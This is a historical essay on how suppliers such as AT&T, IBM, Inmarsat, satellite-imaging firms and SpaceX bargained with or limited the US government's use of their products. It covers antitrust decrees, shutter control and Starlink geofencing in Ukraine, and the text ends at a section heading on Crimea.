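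Furman rejects the suggestion that AT&T took the job mainly to improve its position in the lawsuit. She points to the company's long record of wartime service and notes that the Justice Department refused to postpone the case formally, although little happened in it until 1951. Sandia published her official history while AT&T was running the laboratory, so some sympathy for the company is to be expected. Even so, the documents she reproduces show Wilson raising the lawsuit at almost every stage. In his acceptance letter, he pointed out that the suit would destroy the relationship that qualified AT&T for the work. Patriotism and self-interest were both reasons to accept, and the letters do not show which mattered more to him.

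In the requests that Furman describes, AT&T wanted protection for its reputation and corporate structure. None of the requests concerned the use of the weapons. AT&T ran the laboratory for nearly 44 years, until 1993.

### The Pentagon and the 1956 decree

Sandia was one of several projects that made the Bell System hard for the military to replace. Western Electric and Bell Labs also developed and built missiles, including the Army's Nike antiaircraft missiles, and played a major part in SAGE, a network of radars and computers for defending North America against bombers. A 1964 Western Electric book for new managers lists the company's two major goals as improving communications for the Bell System and doing defense and space work for the government.

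AT&T used this work to seek help with the antitrust case. In *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, a ruling on AT&T's eventual breakup, Judge Harold Greene (1983) draws on a congressional investigation to recount the attempt. In February 1952 the president of Bell Labs, Mervin Kelly, asked Defense Secretary Robert Lovett to help suspend the case until the end of the Korean War. The attorney general refused. Kelly was using the Pentagon's dependence on AT&T to put pressure on the Justice Department, which would not suffer the consequences of a disruption to weapons work.

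AT&T's prospects in the antitrust case improved after Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953. His antitrust chief had inherited 144 active cases and wanted to settle as many as possible. In June the new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, met AT&T's general counsel at a conference in West Virginia. According to the general counsel's memorandum, Brownell said that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case." He also suggested that AT&T could easily identify some practices to give up without real harm to its business.

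AT&T then went back to the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Charles E. Wilson had a letter that AT&T had written delivered by hand to Brownell. It urged him to settle without separating Western Electric from AT&T, and warned that a separation would "effectively disintegrate" an organization on which critical defense projects relied.

The claim could be true even though the company wrote it. Bell Labs designed equipment that Western Electric made, so a court-ordered split in the middle of a missile program could well have caused delays. AT&T was also best placed to know how its divisions worked together. But the Pentagon was relying on AT&T to judge how much the military needed the company, and AT&T had a strong incentive to exaggerate.

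The Justice Department also had other reasons to retreat. When it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated interstate telephone service, for its view, the commission replied that it did not consider separating Western Electric from AT&T necessary. The commissioners had removed a paragraph from a staff lawyer's draft admitting that the FCC did not know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as competition would have made them. The Pentagon's letter gave Attorney General Brownell a respectable reason to retreat, but he was already looking for a way out and the FCC was content, so AT&T might have kept Western Electric even without the letter.

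The two sides settled on January 24, 1956, through a *consent decree*, a court order agreed between the government and the company. IBM settled an antitrust suit of its own in the same week. AT&T kept Western Electric and Bell Labs. In return it accepted limits on its business:

- AT&T could offer only regulated communications services, which kept it out of the computer industry.
- Western Electric could make equipment only for the Bell System and the government.
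- The company had to license its patents to anyone who applied. Existing patents were free, and later ones carried a reasonable royalty.

The exception for government work preserved the arrangement the Pentagon valued. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, AT&T's managers did not think at the time that the ban on computers mattered much.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) found that patent licensing under the decree increased later inventions building on Bell's patents by 17 percent, mostly through young and small companies. In the published version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compare Bell's patents with closely matched patents owned by others and report a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Through the licenses, AT&T gave other industries access to its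 inventions, but it kept the telephone equipment market, which the government had sued to open, largely closed.

### The Pentagon's failure in 1981

A House subcommittee's investigation of the lenient 1956 settlement damaged the reputation of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, whose lawyers had been waiting since the 1960s for another chance against AT&T. In November 1974 the department sued again, this time to make AT&T give up its local telephone companies as well as Western Electric. Long-distance rivals such as MCI needed the local lines to reach their customers, and they complained that AT&T used its ownership of those lines to hold them back.

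The trial opened before Judge Greene on January 15, 1981, five days before Ronald Reagan became president. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, opposed the case. AT&T's lawyers submitted a Defense Department paper arguing that a breakup would threaten the nation's defense communications and harm national security. This claim was more serious than the one in the 1953 letter about weapons projects, because it concerned a network that the armed forces used every day. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige also opposed the suit, partly because his department thought an intact AT&T would help the country compete with Japan. A task force that included Defense and Commerce, but not Justice, formally recommended that Reagan have the case dropped.

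Reagan left the decision to William Baxter, the law professor in charge of the Antitrust Division. Baxter thought AT&T could use steady profits from regulated local service to subsidize its other businesses and undercut competitors. The security argument did not resolve that concern. Attorney General William French Smith supported Baxter, mainly because he resented other departments' interference in a Justice Department case. The Pentagon's intervention also annoyed Judge Greene, who saw it as meddling by the executive branch.

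The attorney general in the 1950s had already wanted to do what the Pentagon asked, but in 1981 the Pentagon was asking the Justice Department to abandon a case that the department believed in and that was going well at trial. On September 11, Judge Greene refused to dismiss the suit, writing that the government's evidence showed violations of antitrust law "in a number of ways over a lengthy period of time."

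AT&T then stopped defending the structure that Weinberger wanted to save. It had hoped Congress would pass a law letting it stay whole, but by November that looked unlikely. Its executives cared most about keeping Western Electric and Bell Labs. They also wanted to escape the 1956 decree, because the computer business they had readily given up was now booming. The local companies were the least profitable part of the group. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to part with them in exchange for keeping the rest and gaining the freedom to sell computers. A government department that relies on a supplier's corporate structure has little protection if the supplier decides to give up part of the company.

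The settlement addressed some of the Pentagon's concerns. The separated local companies had to maintain a central body as a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. Until September 1987, AT&T, Western Electric and Bell Labs also had to give the local companies priority for the research, manufacturing and other support they needed to carry out the decree. The government could therefore use a court order to secure some of the coordination that the Defense Department had said depended on common ownership. The local companies became independent on January 1, 1984.

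AT&T's importance to defense helped it keep Western Electric in 1956 but did not stop the breakup. AT&T did not try to restrict the government's use of its network or its weapons work in any of these disputes, so they are not evidence of whether such a restriction would have held. It had good reason not to try, because its monopoly depended on the tolerance of regulators and antitrust officials, and a quarrel over military policy could have cost it far more than any one defense contract was worth.

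### Qwest and the NSA

A company descended from the Bell System later set a condition on government use. In 2000 the telecommunications company Qwest acquired US West, one of the seven regional companies that emerged from the breakup. In May 2006 USA Today reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, had been collecting Americans' call records from large telephone companies and that Qwest had refused to take part.

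A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive at the time, confirmed the refusal. The lawyer said that when the government requested the records in the fall of 2001, Nacchio asked whether it had a warrant or other legal authority and refused after learning that it did not. A court order would have satisfied Qwest, so its condition was narrower than Anthropic's two bans, which covered even lawful uses.

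Qwest also had unusual leverage because only it had the records of many calls between its own customers. By refusing to share them, it could leave a gap in the NSA's collection, though it could not stop the agency from getting records from other carriers.

Nacchio's claim that the government punished Qwest is much less certain, and no court has found that the government retaliated. In court papers made public in October 2007, he alleged that the NSA first approached the company in February 2001, months before the September 11 attacks, and that Qwest lost valuable classified contracts because it refused. He made the claim while defending himself against criminal insider trading charges, and a jury convicted him in April 2007. The prospect of secret contracts would have helped explain why he was optimistic about Qwest's revenue while selling his shares.

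The companies that cooperated faced dozens of lawsuits from customers. USA Today had named AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth, but Verizon and BellSouth denied handing over records in bulk. The newspaper later said it could not confirm that those two had contracted with the NSA to do so. In 2008 Congress gave carriers immunity for helping with the surveillance that President George W. Bush had authorized after the attacks. A company needed only a certification from the attorney general, which could rest on the government having told the company in writing that the program was lawful. Courts then dismissed the main group of cases. The immunity removed a legal risk for the cooperating companies that Qwest had avoided by insisting on legal process.

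## IBM and its leased machines

International Business Machines (IBM) wrote conditions into its contracts with the US government as well as with private customers. In the early 1930s it owned most of the machines that American offices used to sort and add up records on punched cards. It leased the machines instead of selling them, and required customers to use only IBM's cards in them. Federal agencies used the same machines and later relied on IBM's computers.

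### The terms of the lease

For some thirty years IBM had leased all its punched-card equipment except hand-operated punches. The owner of a machine can alter it, resell it or run it on anyone's supplies, but a customer who leases one has only the rights the lease grants, and the owner can take the machine back.

A clerk recorded data, such as a worker's wages, by punching holes in a card. A sorting machine grouped the cards, and a tabulator, whose electrical brushes made contact through the holes, added up the figures at about 150 cards a minute. In *United States v. International Business Machines Corp*, the trial judge, Woolsey (1935), set out IBM's standard terms. IBM kept title to the machines, and the customer was licensed to use them "at the place and for the work aforesaid." If the customer used any card not bought from IBM, the license ended at once and the customer owed rent for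 the rest of the contract.

Customers who disliked these terms had one alternative supplier, Remington Rand. IBM owned about 86 percent of the tabulating machines in use in the United States, and Remington Rand made nearly all the others. In March 1931 the two companies had agreed not to solicit each other's customers for cards.

The government had negotiated a better lease, which let it use cards from the Government Printing Office if it paid 15 percent more rent on all the machines under the agreement. The surcharge stopped if the government went back to using only IBM's cards.

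The surcharge was steep because customers spent far more on machines than on cards. Over ten years IBM took in an average of about $9.7 million a year from machines and $3.2 million from cards, or roughly $3.04 in rent for each dollar of cards. A 15 percent surcharge on that rent came to 46 cents, so a customer with that mix would save money only by making a dollar's worth of cards for less than about 54 cents. In the Supreme Court's opinion, Justice Harlan Fiske Stone put the government's break-even point at 55 percent of IBM's price. The government still printed cards in large quantities, which suggests that IBM was charging nearly twice what the cards cost to make.

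The government's printing office could already make cards, which probably explains why the government got an option that the standard commercial lease did not contain. But the government had a credible alternative to IBM only for the cards. It also built a few tabulators for the Census Bureau, but they could not do everything that IBM's machines did.

### The 1936 ruling

The public printer, George Carter, complained about the card rule to the Federal Trade Commission in 1927. The commission heard only from the manufacturers and declined to act. In March 1932 the Justice Department sued under section 3 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law. The section bars a company from leasing machinery on the condition that the customer not use a competitor's supplies, if doing so may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly.

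IBM argued that it was protecting its machines. The cards had to be exactly the right size and thickness, and a speck of carbon could let current through where there was no hole and cause a wrong result. Customers would struggle to trace the error and would blame the machine. IBM tested its own cards electrically for such flaws. It also claimed that its patents entitled it to control the cards.

The Court ruled for the government in *IBM v. United States* (1936). Stone accepted that the cards had to be precise, but IBM had conceded that other companies could make suitable ones, and the government's own cards worked well in IBM's machines. IBM could warn customers about bad cards, or require in its leases that all cards meet a specification. The patents made no difference because the Act covers machinery "whether patented or unpatented."

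The printing plant thus helped the government first in negotiating the lease and then in court, where the plant's cards were the best evidence against IBM's technical argument. A customer that had never tried an alternative would have found it much harder to show that the restriction was unnecessary.

The government's special terms did not survive either. Woolsey's December 1935 decree, *United States vs. International Business Machines Corporation, et al*, struck down both the outright ban on using other cards and the higher rent for using them. He had predicted in his opinion that any customers who left IBM would soon be "safe back in the fold." He may have been right, because twenty years later the Justice Department was still trying to reduce IBM's share of card manufacturing.

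### How much Washington needed IBM

While the Justice Department was suing IBM, another part of the government was preparing to give the company its largest job yet. The Social Security Act of 1935 required the government to record the wages of about 26 million workers. Cronin (1985) reports in *Fifty Years of Operations in the Social Security Administration* that the new Social Security Board at first favored an identification number containing three letters. Other agencies had rejected such numbers, largely because only two companies made tabulating machines that could handle letters and the government was suing both. The Board settled on the nine-digit number still in use.

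The Board sent its requirements to 90 equipment companies and received three serious proposals, from IBM, Burroughs and Monroe. Their operating costs were almost the same, but Burroughs and Monroe proposed manual bookkeeping, while IBM offered a fully mechanized system. IBM won the contract in September 1936. IBM's *The birth of Social Security* describes the company as the only one in a position to do the job. Cronin's account supports the narrower claim that IBM was the only finalist offering mechanization, which the Board preferred because it would adapt better to growth and to changes in procedure.

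The Board became more dependent on IBM once the system was running. IBM developed a new machine for the system, the collator, which merged two sets of cards. By 1941 the program was using 578 electric accounting machines, and by 1956 more than 800. IBM also benefited, and its revenue rose 81 percent between 1935 and 1939.

The military became a major customer for IBM's computers in the 1950s. According to IBM, when the Korean War began, its chief executive, Thomas Watson Sr., asked the country's political leaders how the company could help. The result was the 701, which IBM called the Defense Calculator. Ten government and defense customers had ordered one by May 1952. IBM built 19 and rented them for about $16,000 a month, according to Columbia University's *The IBM 701 Defense Calculator*. Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., later recalled that customers kept their orders even though the rent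 had more than doubled from the first estimate of $8,000, so IBM evidently had a good deal of power over price.

SAGE, the air-defense network on which the Bell System also worked, was far bigger. IBM supplied 56 computers at $30 million each, almost $1.7 billion in total, and by 1958 more than 7,000 of its employees were working on the project. The government used the system until January 1984. The Air Force could hardly have replaced these machines in the middle of a crisis, but IBM also depended on the Air Force. According to IBM's own history of the project, 80 percent of the company's computing revenue between 1952 and 1955 came from SAGE. Watson Jr. wrote in his memoir that he had never worked so hard to win a sale. The government had also divided the work, with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory managing the system's integration and other companies supplying the software, communications and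 buildings.

### The 1956 decree

The Justice Department sued IBM again in January 1952. The company settled on January 25, 1956, the day after the AT&T decree, without a trial or any admission of wrongdoing. The settlement, entered by the US District Court for the Southern District of New York as *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1956), covered much more than punched cards.

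IBM now had to offer its machines for sale, and the sale terms could not favor IBM substantially more than its lease terms did. Existing customers had 18 months, starting within a year, to buy the machines they were renting. The price fell by at least 10 percent for each full year of a machine's age. For ten years, any lease of a standard machine for longer than a year had to let the customer cancel after the first year with three months' notice.

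The decree also made it easier to own a machine without depending on its maker. IBM had to sell spare parts, train independent repairers for five years and license its patents. It could not forbid customers to experiment with or alter its machines, though a lease could guard against changes that substantially raised maintenance costs. It also could not require customers to disclose what they would use a standard machine for. That rule did not prohibit limits on use, but it would have made them hard to police.

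Federal agencies were slow to switch from renting computers to buying them. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published the ownership figures given here in *Multiyear Leasing and Government-wide Purchasing of Automatic Data Processing Equipment* (1971). In 1960, more than four years after the decree, agencies owned only 18.5 percent of their computer systems. Each agency made its own decisions, often with money it had to commit within a single year, which made renting easier than buying. In 1961 the president's budget office told agencies to compare the costs of renting and buying. The share they owned rose from 21 percent in 1963 to 50 percent in 1965 and 64 percent in 1970.

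The right to buy IBM's machines also created competitors for IBM. By the end of the 1960s there were about 100 leasing companies, and some bought IBM computers and rented them out for up to 30 percent less than IBM's short-term rates. IBM offered no discount for multi-year leases. GAO calculated that renting 195 of the government's IBM systems from such a company could save up to $44 million over three years. The government had largely ignored these offers.

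### Other suppliers and the Brooks Act

IBM never dominated the government's early computers as it had dominated punched-card machines. The Army paid the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, during the Second World War. The Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1952) lists ENIAC and two other experimental computers at the Army's weapons-testing center in Aberdeen, Maryland, alongside Bell and IBM equipment, and also covers machines from Univac and Raytheon. The National Security Agency followed a similar policy, and its history of its computers covers machines such as Atlas, Bogart, and one from Univac, as well as IBM's commercial models.

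These purchases gave the government alternatives to IBM, though that may not have been their purpose. IBM entered the business late, so agencies that wanted an electronic computer in 1950 had to look elsewhere. In 1951 IBM lost the Census Bureau's business to Univac. According to the Computer History Museum, that loss and the needs of the Korean War led IBM to design the 701 quickly.

By June 1969 the government was renting 1,876 complete computer systems. IBM had supplied 651 of them, and seven other manufacturers, including Univac and Control Data, had supplied 1,138. Rival machines were imperfect substitutes because programs and data prepared for one make of computer generally would not work on another. Traaen (1995) writes in *The Brooks Acts* that IBM generally opposed common standards because incompatibility helped it fend off competitors. A customer with years of records in IBM's format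 would have to pay to convert those records if it switched to a Univac.

Congress tried to strengthen the government's bargaining position with the Brooks Act of October 1965, which put the General Services Administration (GSA) in charge of buying and leasing general-purpose computers for the whole government. The government, the world's largest buyer of computers, could then negotiate as a single customer with IBM, the largest seller. The Act also gave the National Bureau of Standards a basis for setting federal computer standards, which would make it easier to switch suppliers.

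The Act had less effect at first than its wording suggested. In fiscal 1969 the government spent $169 million buying computers, and only $3 million of that went through GSA's central fund. The government already owned half of its systems before the Act passed, so the law cannot explain most of the move away from renting.

The government's suppliers became more varied. According to Washington Technology's *The history of technology procurement* (1996), IBM had made 1,179 of the 12,190 computers the government had in 1979, fewer than Digital Equipment or Sperry Univac. These figures understate IBM's importance because they count a small machine costing less than $50,000 the same as a large one. When Congress repealed the Brooks Act in February 1996, Traaen had already written that IBM was no longer the major supplier and the government no longer the major buyer.

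### Revenue and use

IBM's known conditions all protected its revenue. The card rule preserved a profitable sideline, and leasing brought in continuing rent and prevented a secondhand market that would have competed with new machines. A supplier will normally waive such conditions for enough money, and the government's lease set a price for doing so.

IBM's lease licensed the customer to run the machines "for the work aforesaid," and the government's lease included the same phrase. This was the closest wording to a limit on use. Because the customer could not transfer the license, the phrase more likely served to stop customers from lending machines or taking in other people's work than to control what they did with the machines. In theory, though, IBM could have described the permitted work narrowly and repossessed the machines if an agency used them for something else.

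The court opinions, decrees and agency histories contain no instance of IBM trying to restrict what the US government did with its machines. This is only moderately good evidence that it never tried, because the antitrust lawyers were looking for harm to competition, and a private request to a general or a cabinet secretary might have gone unrecorded. But IBM had little reason to make such a request, since it volunteered for war work and earned most of its computing revenue from air defense.

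The antitrust law that defeated the card rule would do little against a limit on use. Section 3 of the Clayton Act applies when a supplier keeps its customer from using a competitor's goods, and Anthropic's ban on using Claude for mass surveillance left the Pentagon free to buy another company's model for that purpose. IBM's argument about faulty cards resembles Anthropic's claim that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Stone answered IBM that a specification for the cards would protect the machines just as well. A government could similarly propose a performance test in place of a ban, which would address a concern about reliability but not an objection to the use itself.

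Buying a supplier's machines and funding alternatives both reduce its leverage, whatever it asks for. An agency that owned its computer did not need IBM's permission to put it to a new use, and IBM could not repossess it. The agency still needed someone to maintain the machine, so the rules on spare parts and repair training mattered almost as much as the right to buy.

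## Satellite communications and imagery before Starlink

Neither AT&T nor IBM seems to have tried to limit what the US government did with its products. The satellite organization Inmarsat had such a limit from the start because its founding treaty required it to act only for peaceful purposes. American companies that sell satellite images of the Earth face the reverse, since they must accept the government's conditions before they can operate.

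### "Exclusively for peaceful purposes"

Inmarsat began in 1979 as the International Maritime Satellite Organization, which governments set up to improve communications at sea, especially distress calls. *Recent Developments at Inmarsat* (Auckenthaler, 1995), written by the organization's general counsel, describes it as a public-private hybrid. By then 79 states had joined the treaty, but the telecommunications bodies they designated paid for and ran the system, and about 60 percent of the ownership was private. Inmarsat was still the only global satellite system selling mobile communications, though the larger navies also had military satellites.

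Article 3 of the Inmarsat treaty said that the organization "shall act exclusively for peaceful purposes," without defining "peaceful." Inmarsat began service in February 1982 using capacity on the Marisat satellites, which Comsat, its American member company, had created for the US Navy as well as for merchant shipping.

Two months later Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, and Britain sent a naval task force to retake them. That October, a defense minister told Parliament that the task force had sent still pictures home through Inmarsat, which he called a "well established procedure" on ships with the right equipment (Hansard, 1982). He had been asked about getting pictures back to Britain, so his answer does not show that commanders sent orders over the system. He did not mention any objection from Inmarsat.

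Lawyers disagreed over whether the US Navy's use of Inmarsat to support its operations in the 1991 Gulf War was "peaceful". According to Waldrop (2003), in *Integration of Military and Civilian Space Assets*, Inmarsat's chief lawyer thought the word suggested something unrelated to armed conflict. Comsat's general counsel took the broader view that military vehicles could carry Inmarsat terminals and use them freely in peacetime, and that in wartime forces could use them for humanitarian purposes or in support of United Nations resolutions. Because the Security Council had authorized force against Iraq, the Navy's use was permitted under the Comsat counsel's reading.

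Inmarsat later largely adopted that position. According to Auckenthaler, it once held that a ship involved in armed conflict could use the system only for distress, safety and humanitarian messages. By 1995 it also let forces acting under the Security Council use the system, even while they were fighting.

Gantt (2003), in *The Concept of "Peaceful Purposes"/"Peaceful Uses"*, goes further and argues that "peaceful" meant "non-aggressive," which would allow any military use consistent with the right of self-defense. The United States had long read the word that way in space law. The choice of reading decides whether a navy at war could use the system:

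| Meaning of "peaceful" | Falklands, 1982 | Gulf, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to armed conflict, except for distress, safety and humanitarian messages | Barred | Barred |
| Open to forces acting under the Security Council | Barred, since the Council had not authorized force | Allowed |
| Non-aggressive | Allowed, if Britain was defending itself | Allowed |

Gantt cites navies' use of Inmarsat, which he says could suggest that member states understood the clause in this way. That is weak support, because states may also tolerate a breach that they do not want to argue about. The Antarctic Treaty also reserves that continent for "peaceful purposes", and it expressly forbids military measures there. But Gantt has a better argument from the treaty behind Intelsat, the older organization that carried international telephone and television traffic. That treaty explicitly excluded "military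 purposes" from certain specialized services, and the governments that founded Inmarsat a few years later did not copy those words.

Even Intelsat's plainer wording had little effect. It did not apply to the public telephone and data services that made up most of Intelsat's business. Gantt notes that the technology made government and private traffic on those services practically indistinguishable. Intelsat would therefore have had no practical way to enforce a ban on military messages there.

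Enforcement was also a problem for Inmarsat. The treaty made each government responsible for ensuring that its own designated company followed the rules, so the US government was supposed to make sure that Comsat did not help the US Navy break them. Votes on Inmarsat's governing council depended on investment shares, which depended on how much each member used the system, so the companies with the most traffic had the most say. Waldrop writes that, whatever the right reading of the rules in 1991, the naval uses "occurred and were tolerated."

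In 1999 the member states turned Inmarsat's business into a private company and kept a small treaty body, now the International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO), to oversee its maritime safety services. Lyall (2004), a legal scholar, still had doubts about the change. The current convention (IMSO, 2024) keeps the peaceful-purposes clause but applies it to the oversight body, which has no satellites that a navy could use.

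Inmarsat sought military business. Waldrop found it advertising to armed forces by 2003, and *Crew Welfare Solution for the Fragata A.R.A. Libertad* (2020) promotes its work for an Argentine Navy training ship. The US Department of Justice (2008) and other agencies asked the FCC to approve a change of corporate control only if Inmarsat kept certain security commitments, and the companies did not object.

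Governments could use Inmarsat for warships without repealing its limit to "peaceful" use, because they could choose a convenient meaning of the word, and the organization had neither a clear text to hold them to nor much independence from them. A company that writes its own terms, as SpaceX did for Starlink, can at least say what it meant by them. Waldrop expected any future limits to come more from concern for profit than from policy. She pointed out that Spot Image, a French seller of satellite pictures, did not restrict the US-led coalition's use of its data in Iraq in 2003, although France strongly opposed the war.

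### The rescue of Iridium

Inmarsat stopped being the only global mobile satellite system in the late 1990s. Its best-known new competitor was Iridium, a network of 66 satellites backed by the electronics company Motorola. The satellites orbited at about 780 kilometers, roughly a fiftieth of the altitude of Inmarsat's, so customers could use a handset not much bigger than an ordinary cell phone. Too few people wanted one, and Iridium filed for bankruptcy in August 1999, nine months after it began service. Motorola prepared to take the satellites out of orbit.

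The Pentagon wanted the network to survive, so in December 2000 it signed a two-year contract for unlimited use with Iridium Satellite, a new company whose investors were buying the system for about $25 million. Waldrop puts the contract at $36 million a year, which means the government agreed to pay more in the first year than the investors paid for the whole network. The contractor General Dynamics added encryption and built a ground station in Hawaii to connect the military's calls. The Pentagon renewed the contract in 2002.

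The military could not soon have replaced Iridium's network, since a new one would have taken years to build and launch. Under Nash's bargaining model, that should have given the company considerable power. But without the Pentagon's money, the company might have had no network to sell. Both sides had a great deal to lose, and they settled on terms that kept the satellites in orbit and gave the military unlimited calls. Iridium's owners could reasonably expect a good price, but demanding control over how soldiers used the phones would have put their main source of revenue at risk. There is no sign that they made such a demand.

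### Licenses and shutter control

The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) prohibited anyone subject to US jurisdiction from operating a private imaging satellite without a license, and that is still the rule. The Commerce Department issues the licenses through an office of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The current rules cover anyone operating in the United States and any "U.S. person," so an American company cannot avoid them by running its satellites from abroad.

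The license carries conditions. Waldrop describes those in force in the early 2000s:

- The company had to control its satellites from within the United States and tell the government about significant foreign agreements.
- It had to keep a record of everything it had pointed its satellites at in the past year and let the government see it.
- The government could change, suspend or end the license if the company ignored national security concerns.

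The most disputed condition was *shutter control*, under which the company had to stop taking or selling pictures of an area if the government decided that national security, foreign policy or an international obligation required it. During such a period, the company had to guarantee the government access to the pictures in encrypted form. The government could therefore cut off every other customer while keeping the military supplied, which left the company little room to set its own conditions on how the pictures were used.

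Some licenses went further. A company with what officials called a two-tiered license could sell pictures up to a certain quality to anyone but had to reserve its satellite's full abilities for the US government and customers the government approved. The license for Space Imaging's planned half-meter system (able to show objects about half a meter across) required the company to hold each picture for 24 hours before release.

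The government had a strong case for these powers. Sharp, recent pictures can show an enemy where troops are gathering, and a company cannot reliably know which customers will pass them on. Opponents argued that shutter control was censorship before publication, which US courts almost never allow. According to Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism*, an association of broadcast news directors promised to challenge the power in court the first time the government used it. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that customers who feared losing access in a crisis would buy from foreign companies, and the American industry would shrink.

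Officials took the commercial objection seriously. In February 2000 the departments involved agreed to limit shutter control to the smallest area and shortest time necessary, and to consider milder measures such as delays. In 2020 the government replaced its licensing rules so that the United States would remain the "flag of choice" for imaging companies (Federal Register, 2020). The new rules require officials to consider, among other things, the availability of data from other countries. The state is limited in what it can put in a license because a company can start up in another country instead, but this limit is strongest before the company has built anything.

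### Buying the pictures of Afghanistan

When the United States began bombing Afghanistan on October 7, 2001, Space Imaging was the only commercial company whose satellite images could show objects about a meter across, according to *For Their Eyes Only* (Patterson 2001). The company had launched the satellite, Ikonos, in 1999. Its license allowed the government to restrict imaging for national security reasons, a power known as shutter control. Instead of using that power, the Pentagon's National Imagery and Mapping Agency bought exclusive rights to the Ikonos images of Afghanistan.

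The contract took effect on the first day of the bombing and was renewable monthly, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Aviation Week's *Shutter Control* reports that it cost $1,912,500 a month. Space Imaging promised not to "sell, distribute, release, share or provide" its pictures of the region to anyone else. In November the agency extended the deal to at least January 5, 2002. At the reported price, the three months cost about $5.7 million.

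Critics called the arrangement "checkbook shutter control," because news organizations and aid groups lost the pictures just as they would have under a government order. But they had no order to challenge in court. Space Imaging's spokesman called the deal "a sound business transaction" and said that the government wanted more capacity. That may well have been true, since the military was using the pictures to assess bomb damage. The purchase also spared the government a lawsuit in which it could have lost the power to issue such orders. France instead forbade Spot Image outright to sell pictures of Afghanistan to others, FlightGlobal reported.

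Space Imaging was in a poor position to charge a high price, even though Ikonos had no commercial equal. If it had refused to sell, the government could still have ordered it to stop supplying its other customers in the region. The company was also "struggling," according to UPI (2001), and could hope for much more government work if it cooperated. A later contract with the same agency guaranteed it at least $120 million over three years.

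A shutter-control order could have taken effect almost at once, unlike the seizure of a shipyard, which the government had decided against in the Bethlehem Steel case. The government could therefore negotiate with the order as a real alternative, and the drawbacks it had to weigh would have been mainly legal and political.

### Ukraine in 2025 and Iran in 2026

A government that buys satellite imagery for its allies can also cut off their access to it. In March 2025, while pressing Ukraine to negotiate with Russia, the Trump administration suspended Ukraine's access to a US program that shares commercial imagery with partner countries. Much of the imagery came from the American company Maxar. Because Washington had bought the images and controlled access to them, it needed neither shutter control nor Maxar's agreement. Maxar said that each of its customers decides how to share what it buys.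 The administration restored access the following week, after talks with Ukraine in Saudi Arabia.

During the 2026 war with Iran, the US government asked American companies to withhold satellite images voluntarily. Planet Labs, a California company with a large fleet of imaging satellites, had already begun delaying its own. On March 6 it announced a 96-hour delay on new images of the Gulf states, and it later extended the delay to 14 days and widened the area. It said it wanted to prevent adversaries from using the images to attack the United States and its allies.

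On April 4, Planet told customers that it would indefinitely withhold pictures of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone, as Shakil (2026) reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. The restriction applied to pictures taken since March 9, and Planet expected it to last until the war ended. It would release pictures case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. News organizations had used such pictures to verify strikes and assess damage, and they said the change could badly hamper their work, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026).

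Planet wrote in an email, quoted in Free Press Journal's *Eyes in the Sky Go Dark*, that the government had asked all imagery providers to do this "voluntarily." Planet may have agreed willingly, since it had already imposed delays of its own. It would have had good reason to agree in any case, because it needs US licenses to operate its satellites and launch new ones, and it sells images to the US government. Like the Ikonos purchase, a request was also harder for news organizations to challenge than an order.

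Inmarsat's lawyers argued about the limit on the system's use after navies had begun using it. An imaging company, by contrast, accepts the government's conditions before it has satellites in orbit or customers, when objecting would leave it with no business. By the time a war makes its pictures valuable, it has already spent its money and agreed to the terms in writing. These conditions don't apply to satellites that need no American license. For example, TheWrap's report on Planet's restrictions included a picture of a burning Gulf port taken in March by Europe's public Copernicus satellites.

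## Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, sells internet access through its Starlink satellite network. Ukraine's army has relied on it since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. SpaceX limited how Ukrainian soldiers could use the service and could enforce those limits in the middle of a battle, which Inmarsat never managed with its peaceful-purposes clause. But Ukraine was a foreign user. SpaceX's own government, the United States, helped pay for the service, and the limits did not affect American forces.

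### Who paid for the terminals

Two days after the invasion, Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian deputy prime minister, asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink terminals, the devices that connect users to the satellites. Musk replied within ten hours that the service was active. According to Reuters (2025), SpaceX had been discussing Starlink for Ukraine with the US government since before the war.

Other donors bought much of the equipment, though Musk received most of the public credit. In *Musk's SpaceX says it can no longer pay for critical satellite services*, Marquardt reported, from documents that SpaceX sent to the Pentagon in September 2022, that Ukraine then had about 20,000 terminals. Governments and other donors had paid at least part of the cost of about 85 percent of them. Poland had paid for almost 9,000, and the United States had provided almost 1,700.

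SpaceX said it had covered about 70 percent of the cost of the connections. It valued its best service at $4,500 a month per terminal, although most terminals were on a $500 plan and ordinary customers in Ukraine paid $60. The value of SpaceX's donation therefore depends heavily on which price one uses.

Donors who bought Starlink terminals gained no control over the service, because a terminal works only if SpaceX's network accepts it. A federal agency that owned an IBM computer, by contrast, could keep running it without IBM's approval.

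### Control by location, account and speed

SpaceX's main tool is *geofencing*, which means switching a service on or off according to the user's location. The company's internal map divides its coverage into hexagonal cells. A person familiar with the arrangement told CNN that by October 2022, Ukraine had to ask for service each time it liberated an area.

SpaceX can also identify each terminal and its account, so it can disconnect one user without affecting others nearby. It can set a maximum speed, which disconnects terminals on fast drones. SpaceX can apply all these controls without the user's cooperation, whereas Anthropic had to rely on the Pentagon to respect its bans on certain uses of Claude.

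But controls based on a terminal's location and speed are crude, because neither shows how the terminal is being used. A geofence that cuts off an artillery unit also cuts off the field hospital next to it, and a speed limit stops drones defending cities as well as attack drones.

### The refusal over Crimea

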